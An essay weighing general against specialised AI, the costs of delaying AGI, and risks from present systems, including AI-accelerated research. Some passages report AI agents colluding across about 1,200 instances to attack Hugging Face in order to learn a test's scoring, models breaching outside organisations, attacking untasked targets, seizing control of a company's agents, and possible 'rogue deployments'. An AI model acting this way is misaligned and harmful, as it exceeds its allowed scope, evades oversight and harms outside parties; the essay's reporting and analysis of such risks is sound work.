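Suppose G is $1 billion, A is $1 million and S is $3 million. The general model is cheaper if it serves more than 500 markets. But once the developer has spent the $1 billion, entering another market costs it $1 million, while a new competitor has to spend $3 million. That gives the developer a strong reason to enter every market it can.

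Specialised AI systems are cheaper to run than general ones. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize, predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one AGI given the same total data and computation, because a general system has to run an enormous network even for a simple question. The essay gives no data for this prediction, but its point about running costs is sound.

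In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion weights, trained on a hospital's own messages, sorted patients' requests better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 70 times as many weights. The comparison was unequal because Qwen had not been trained on the hospital's data, but a hospital that wants to sort messages can easily train a small model on its own messages.

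Whether a specialist model saves money depends on how many messages it handles. Suppose, using invented prices, that a general model costs 2 cents a message. An equally accurate specialist costs 0.1 cents a message, plus $60,000 to build and $20,000 a year to maintain.

| Messages a day | Yearly saving on running costs | Yearly saving after maintenance | Time to recover the $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
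| 1,000 | $6,935 | −$13,065 | Never |
| 10,000 | $69,350 | $49,350 | About 15 months |
| 100,000 | $693,500 | $673,500 | About 1 month |

Small differences in accuracy can outweigh the price of computation. If each mistake costs $5 of staff time, one extra mistake in every hundred messages adds 5 cents a message. The specialist saves only 1.9 cents a message, so it would lose money at any volume if it were one percentage point less accurate. If it were one point more accurate, it would save 6.9 cents a message in total.

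Falling prices for general models can also make a specialist not worth its cost. If the general model's price fell to half a cent per message, the hospital with 10,000 messages a day would save only $14,600 a year by using the specialist, less than the cost of maintaining it. The return on a specialist therefore depends partly on how quickly general models improve.

### Technical and commercial pressure

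Some of this pressure is technical and would exist even if nobody sold AI. A university laboratory would still find that broad training helps with narrow skills, and that some systems learn better when they can act and see the result. However, these findings mostly concern how to make a capable model.

The wish to put one model into every market is commercial, and so is some of the reluctance to fund alternatives. Commenting on the *Nature Medicine* study in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that this pattern of general models beating specialized ones is a big reason why his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. If other funders think the same way, specialized tools will get less money, which will partly explain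 their weaker results.

Developers have also written commercial aims into their definitions of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote OpenAI's 2018 definition, which refers to autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By that definition, a very capable tool that leaves people in charge doesn't count as success. Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits.

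Pressure towards autonomy is partly technical and partly commercial. A person needs a minute to check a decision, which is a technical limit, but whether that delay matters depends on what competitors do and what customers will accept. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

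### When limited systems can win

Buyers want results, but they also want to avoid expensive mistakes. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gave models 333 clinical tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of them, but it passed only 29.4% when it also had to ask every essential question and complete every necessary clinical action. A hospital could reasonably buy this model to advise doctors but not to replace a whole consultation. These results are a reason to limit a model's autonomy, not its breadth. That reason may not last, since the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 16.8%.

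Privacy can be a reason to choose small specialist models, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. It could also run a general model whose weights are public, but it would need more powerful computers.

*Satisf-AI*, an essay that responds partly to Gwern, argues that narrow systems could remove much of the demand for general agents by being good enough. For example, slightly better film recommendations may not be worth vastly more computation. The essay accepts that this argument is weaker for decision-making, where competition may still favour sophisticated agents, and suggests taboos and research policies to counteract that pressure. The argument is also weak for trading, where a slightly better rival can take most of the profit.

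Liability could change the choice more directly. Suppose checking a case takes a minute of a professional's time, which costs $2, and prevents one serious mistake in every 10,000 cases. If a serious mistake does $50,000 of harm, the check prevents an average of $5 of harm per case. A firm that has to pay for the harm will keep the reviewer. If its customers bear the harm, the firm saves $2 a case by removing the reviewer, even though the firm and its customers together lose an average of $3 a case.

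Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That seems right, because the $2 saving remains. The rule also has to cover the firm's competitors, or customers may move to a cheaper firm that checks nothing.

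## How much benefit is available without general AI, and what waiting costs

A society that holds back from general, autonomous AI gives up the benefits those systems would have brought. Aguirre thinks the loss would be small. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", partly because people have barely started to use the systems they have. He also thinks AI can do much of its good by helping experts. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so developers can give them better tools instead of building artificial physicists and researchers.

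### How much firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, gives 24.6% for early October. Large firms use AI more, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

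Other measures are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey isn't a good guide to the typical firm.

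Much of this use is shallow. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI. But according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, so few of them can have used the best models heavily. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The share of hours has probably risen a good deal since.

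The effect on profits is also limited so far. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) quotes McKinsey's finding that 37% of respondents report a positive effect on earnings before interest and tax. The respondents judged this themselves, and the effect could be very small.

So firms have a lot of unused capacity. Its value depends on what happens when people do use AI heavily, and some of the best evidence of this comes from programming.

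### Two studies of programmers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

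Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Because AI may not have caused the whole increase, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

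Code review didn't keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. That is reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and nobody measured what the extra code achieved.

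Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to follow the gains further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. The table shows average output after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

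| Measure | Output, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits therefore led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps became more common on most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but people didn't spend more time on new apps in total, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss a lot of value.

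The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still do some of the stages, and those stages limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that AI output A and human effort H matter equally:

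output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and raising A without limit raises it by at most 26%, because H is still 1.

### Whether better models are the bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect results like these. They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies build applications with them, and people adopt the applications and gradually change how they work. Methods can improve within months, while adoption takes decades. In this sense they call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and expect its effects on the economy to be very large but slow.

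If they are right, a halt to new methods might sacrifice little benefit for many years, because firms would still be learning to use the old ones. But adoption may instead be slow because current models make too many mistakes. In that case, better models would speed up adoption, and a halt would sacrifice a lot of benefit.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples fits the second explanation better. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had looked accurate in testing, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals that were slow to adopt this tool were right, and a better tool would have helped.

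The programming studies support both explanations. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of using AI to 1.99 times after nine, which suggests that practice matters. Adoption also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, stronger models came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of those models from that of practice. When they ran the same test on August 2025, a month with no model release, they found an effect as large as for the real releases.

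Demirer and colleagues have better evidence that newer systems add benefit. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With both kinds of agent added, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, and the effect changed after major model launches.

People review AI's code largely because it may be wrong, so a system reliable enough to need no checking would remove one of the stages that limit output. AGI, as defined here, could also do the other human stages. These studies measure what people gain from AI while they remain part of the process, so they can't show that AGI would add little. The unused capacity of existing AI is a good reason to expect further gains for years after a halt, but a much weaker reason to think that little would be lost by halting.

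### Medicine, science and mathematics

Some of the clearest benefits to patients come from narrow tools. In Sweden's MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had breast screening either with or without AI to help read the scans. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that those with AI did 44% fewer readings. The comparisons of general models with OpenEvidence and its rivals didn't measure whether patients became healthier. In science, narrow systems produced the advances in protein structure and weather forecasting.

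In mathematics, by contrast, general models have recently done better than specialised ones. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal languages. A year later, a general Gemini model solved five of six in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from work with a general model.

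Proof-checking software has already certified that proof, so it is unusually well verified for such a new result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which is far easier than checking the proof. But mathematicians usually also want to know why a theorem is true, and a certificate doesn't explain that.

If developers had frozen their models in early 2025, the world would probably not have this proof yet. A policy that allowed only specialist systems might also have delayed it. But Alpöge steered the work, so the proof isn't evidence that mathematics needs a fully autonomous system. A policy that permits strong general models under human direction seems to give up much less than a freeze would. Nobody can make the same comparison for a cure for ageing, because no system of either kind has produced one.

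### Aguirre's case for waiting and Bostrom's reply

Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that waiting keeps the option open, whereas a catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. If AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can still have it once someone knows how to build AGI safely, and almost everyone will be there to enjoy it.

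If superintelligence is delayed, some people will die before they can benefit from it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over ten years. He hopes that superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of a heart condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

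### A ten-year delay

Suppose that launching AGI today carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 5%. Let V be the value of a successful launch today, and c the share of that value lost with each year of delay. Launching now is worth 0.90V on average. Waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − c)¹⁰ × V, so waiting is better if

(1 − c)¹⁰ > 0.90 / 0.95

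This is true when c is below about 0.54% a year, or 5.3% over the decade. The threshold depends heavily on how much the risk falls.

| Risk if launched now | Risk after ten years | Waiting is better if each year costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.95% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.17% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.97% |

If future generations count as much as people alive today, c may be tiny. If humanity could last a million years, with its value spread evenly over that time, a ten-year delay would lose 0.001% of the total, and almost any reduction in risk would justify the delay. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

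However, c must also include the chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic destroys civilisation during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the risk from AGI. In the model, the best time to launch is when safety is improving no faster, in proportion, than the background danger accumulates. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

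### If only people now alive count

Delay does much more harm to people now alive. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If a successful AGI would have saved nearly all of those people, each year of delay means losing about 0.76% of the population. This is more than 0.54%, so launching now is slightly better.

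Bostrom's own model favours launching more strongly. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives more expected years of life whenever

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

Launching is therefore better at any risk below about 97%. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

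He then allows for delay. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk of catastrophe falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk halves every ten years, r is about 0.069 and the acceptable risk is 26%. A 10% risk is well below that, so under the model it is best to launch at once. Launching now gives 1,260 expected years of life per person, compared with about 1,045 after a ten-year delay.

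But a death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, over three times the real figure of 0.76%. It gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, since most people with about forty years left won't die in the next ten. Using the real figure, the acceptable risk falls from 26% to 9%, and the best delay is about a year and a half. Waiting the full ten years gives about 1,240 years of life, slightly fewer than the 1,260 from launching now. If ten years of work cut the risk to 1% instead of 5%, waiting would be better even for people now alive.

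Even with his higher death rate, Bostrom sometimes recommends delaying the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The best delay tends to be longer if people care less about years in the distant future. People who are old, ill or very poor have more reason to want an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay.

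In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the paper's ethical assumption settles the answer in advance, because nearly any gamble looks worthwhile if only present lives count and only AI can greatly extend them. Others pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that people now alive want their children and humanity to survive. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the paper's ethical view all things considered, but thinks it is worth working out as part of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that governments already put far more weight on living citizens than on distant generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, takes the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

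The point about what living people want seems right, and it matters a lot when the calculation is this close. If someone would give up a few expected years of life to make human extinction less likely, they have a reason to wait that a count of life-years leaves out.

### How much safety a delay would buy

The ten-year example assumes that waiting halves the risk, but waiting alone does not reduce it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an AGI system to study. He would therefore move quickly until someone can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. The intermediate strategy stops earlier, while researchers can study only weaker systems. If a decade of research on those systems cut the risk from 10% to only 9%, waiting would be worthwhile only if each year of delay reduced the benefit of AGI by less than 0.11%.

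Bostrom's plan has its own weakness, because the developer would have to contain a finished AGI during the tests and resist using it. The leading developer would also have little time, since Bostrom thinks it is only a few months ahead of its competitors.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice facing a laboratory that can pause. A pause gives researchers time to learn how to make later development safer, but the laboratory remains exposed to any danger from its current systems. Another month of pause is worthwhile when the added safety outweighs the risk from those systems during that month. The laboratory will also have more computing power when it resumes, so it may not be able to continue at the pace it would otherwise have followed. Bostrom also worries that better chips and algorithms could make progress after a pause dangerously fast. He adds that a temporary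 pause could become a permanent ban, which would eliminate the option that Aguirre wants to preserve.

Medical progress from AI tools would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. The risk of dying during those 50 years would then be lower than the risk over ten years at today's death rates. He doubts that tools will reduce deaths so quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

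## Dangers that remain if AI stays at its present level

The ten-year calculation left out the risk from existing AI. This makes waiting look safer than it may be, because people would still be living with that AI for those ten years. If existing systems carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the risk over ten years would be about 4.9%, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of cutting the risk from AGI from 10% to 5%. Nobody knows the real figure, but researchers learned a good deal in 2026 about what existing systems can do for an attacker and what can happen when supervision fails.

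### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. However, the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

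OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own product in *Path to Astra*, published in September. The company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserves this level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months earlier.

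The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full abilities to a small group of testers. Much of the protection against misuse comes from filters and restricted access like this, and the underlying model may refuse much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that when the model was tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A freeze at today's level would therefore be safe from misuse only while the filters worked and nobody stole the weights.

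### Biological weapons and narrow systems

The evidence on biology is less alarming, though also less certain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. About half could use language models. Of those, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

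These percentages amount to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With groups this small, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The trial is good evidence against mid-2025 models giving novices a huge benefit, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

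Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It says the model still has weaknesses that limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. A novice and a trained biologist need different kinds of help, so the trial can't show how much a model would help an expert.

Keeping only narrow systems would not remove the danger, as Aguirre accepts. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina and colleagues, describes how they reversed a program that normally steers the search for medicines away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making such a substance is much harder than designing it, but the program needed hardly any generality or autonomy to propose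 them.

### Many agents acting together

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In an investigation published the following month, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

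The agents launched a serious attack on an outside company without being asked to. The fairly ordinary aim of doing well on a test was enough to cause this, without any plan to seize power. Much of the danger came from agents sharing what they found, so an evaluator who had studied one agent at a time could easily have missed it. OpenAI was also slow to notice. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

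Other incidents suggest that this was not a single company's mistake. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) adds that Google and Meta have also reported models taking forbidden or unexpected actions in testing, so far without major consequences. In September, the UK institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

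In a smaller case, a safeguard backfired. Mowshowitz quotes a start-up co-founder whose lead agent stopped working when a legitimate security question triggered a content filter. Another agent then took over the company's whole group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked the other co-founder out of his main means of controlling them. This is one person's account, but it shows how a safety measure designed for a single conversation can have odd effects in a group of agents.

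People disagree about how close these dangers come to catastrophe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that developers' internal agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone's knowledge, and that they had some motive for doing so. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Both could be right, because starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than keeping a large one going after people find it. A freeze on training would not hold this risk constant, because companies could still run more agents, connect them to more systems and give them better scaffolding.

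### How models speed up work on their successors

A researcher testing an idea for improving a model has to write code, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI has helped most visibly with the code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, although the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

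Faster coding also changes which experiments people try. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. With AI, they try far more of them. Models can also make training more efficient. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are the company's own unaudited figures, and real training code probably has much less waste to remove.

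People still run the research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

### How METR reached its estimate

The estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

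The number is quite sensitive to the method. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

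The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a single jump in ability. Without that jump, the later trend looks less steep. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could be read this way, but thinks the newer unreleased ones rule it out. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main evidence. That is a fair reply, but the public would have to trust evidence that Anthropic redacted. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

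METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. A model's capability depends on the computation used in training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Let c be the yearly progress from more computation and s the progress from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing as before, overall progress doubles when algorithms improve k times as fast, where

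c + ks = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

Cotra puts k at about 2.5 to 3, assuming that computing power used to contribute between half as much as algorithms and as much as them. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the acceleration, and AI's share of it, are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If progress depends on the square root of each, and computing power follows its old trend, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

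Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

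The square-root assumption also implies that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. Demirer and colleagues found that one input replaces another much less easily in software, which is why even unlimited AI output added only 26% in the earlier example. If AI research worked like that, faster researchers alone could not have doubled its pace. Perhaps inputs are easier to substitute in research than in shipping an app, or AI also helps people learn more from each experiment. If not, the true acceleration is probably smaller than METR thinks.

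### Anthropic's threshold and Naam's objections

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

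Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 says internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A stock-market filing the next day says the company has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one model while the filing covers the company's direction.

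Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that any of this leads to a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes twice as much research as the one before, and that the last doubling took 12 months. If that doubling of ability also doubled the speed of research, the next one will take 12 months too. If it tripled the speed, the next will take 8 months and the one after that about 5, so progress keeps accelerating. But if it made research only 15% faster, the next doubling will take almost 21 months unless the company adds people and computing power. Five gains of 15% compound to about a doubling, so this last case is roughly what Naam means by a loop that is five times too weak.

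| Source | What it assessed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November | Anthropic's rate of progress, including unreleased models | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Anthropic, September system card | Internal measures when it released Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| Anthropic's filing, November | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |
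| Naam, September | Whether AI's help can sustain further progress by itself | Feedback 5 to 10 times too weak |

METR and Naam mostly answer different questions. A company can double its speed once and then slow down again as ideas get harder to find. Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, lists a lack of visible acceleration among his main arguments. METR's evidence from unreleased models weakens that argument, but it has much less effect on his arguments about diminishing returns and the growing cost of each advance. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident.

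The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks automated research will improve suddenly, as AI mathematics did, because researchers can check the results in both fields. The comparison is reasonable for small experiments but weaker for ideas that only a huge training run can test, since a faster researcher still has to wait for the computers.

Even without a runaway process, faster research would make a halt less stable. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to one-eighth in two years. If AI assistance doubled the rate, it would fall to one sixty-fourth. People using frozen models could therefore bring the forbidden next generation within reach of many more groups, making a halt harder to enforce.

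### Jobs, persuasion and power

Some harms come from the spread of AI rather than from stronger models, so freezing AI at its present level would not remove them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers in August 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19% below that of their peers. Most firms still use AI lightly, so wider use of existing models could bring further losses for these workers along with further economic gains.

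Existing models are very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A campaign that can't find more good canvassers to hire can still run as many copies of a model as it can afford.

Current AI also gives its developers power that the public doesn't share. In October 2026 Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, and its staff were using such models in their work. A freeze on training would not by itself make a company share its internal models. Restricting dangerous abilities to approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, protects against misuse but leaves a few companies to decide who gets the strongest tools.

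### Whether defenders can use the time

The same models can make the world safer. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding up applications that help people avoid catastrophe, including forecasting, tools for negotiating and checking agreements, and defences against threats such as pandemics. A defence is far more useful if it arrives before the danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want people to prepare training data and scaffolding early, so that each tool is ready as soon as models are good enough. Many of these tools don't need a fully autonomous system, so they fit the intermediate strategy well.

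The danger to software security has the most evidence behind it. Rodriguez notes that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can fix a flaw permanently, so in principle a freeze would let them fix every flaw that a model of fixed ability can find. But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced these discoveries in April, it said over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

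Engineers could also use AI to prove that important programs are free of whole classes of flaws. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, but proving properties of messy commercial software is a different task.

In biology, a useful defence is for companies that make DNA to screen their orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The United States now has a national policy on such screening. Screening helps whether or not an attacker uses AI, but only where companies do it.

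The tools for forecasting and coordination are less developed. Halawi and colleagues' system forecast less accurately than a human crowd, though it used much older models. One promising use would be an AI inspector that reads a company's confidential data and reports only whether the company has kept an agreement. That might have reduced the problem METR had with redactions, if both sides had trusted the inspector.

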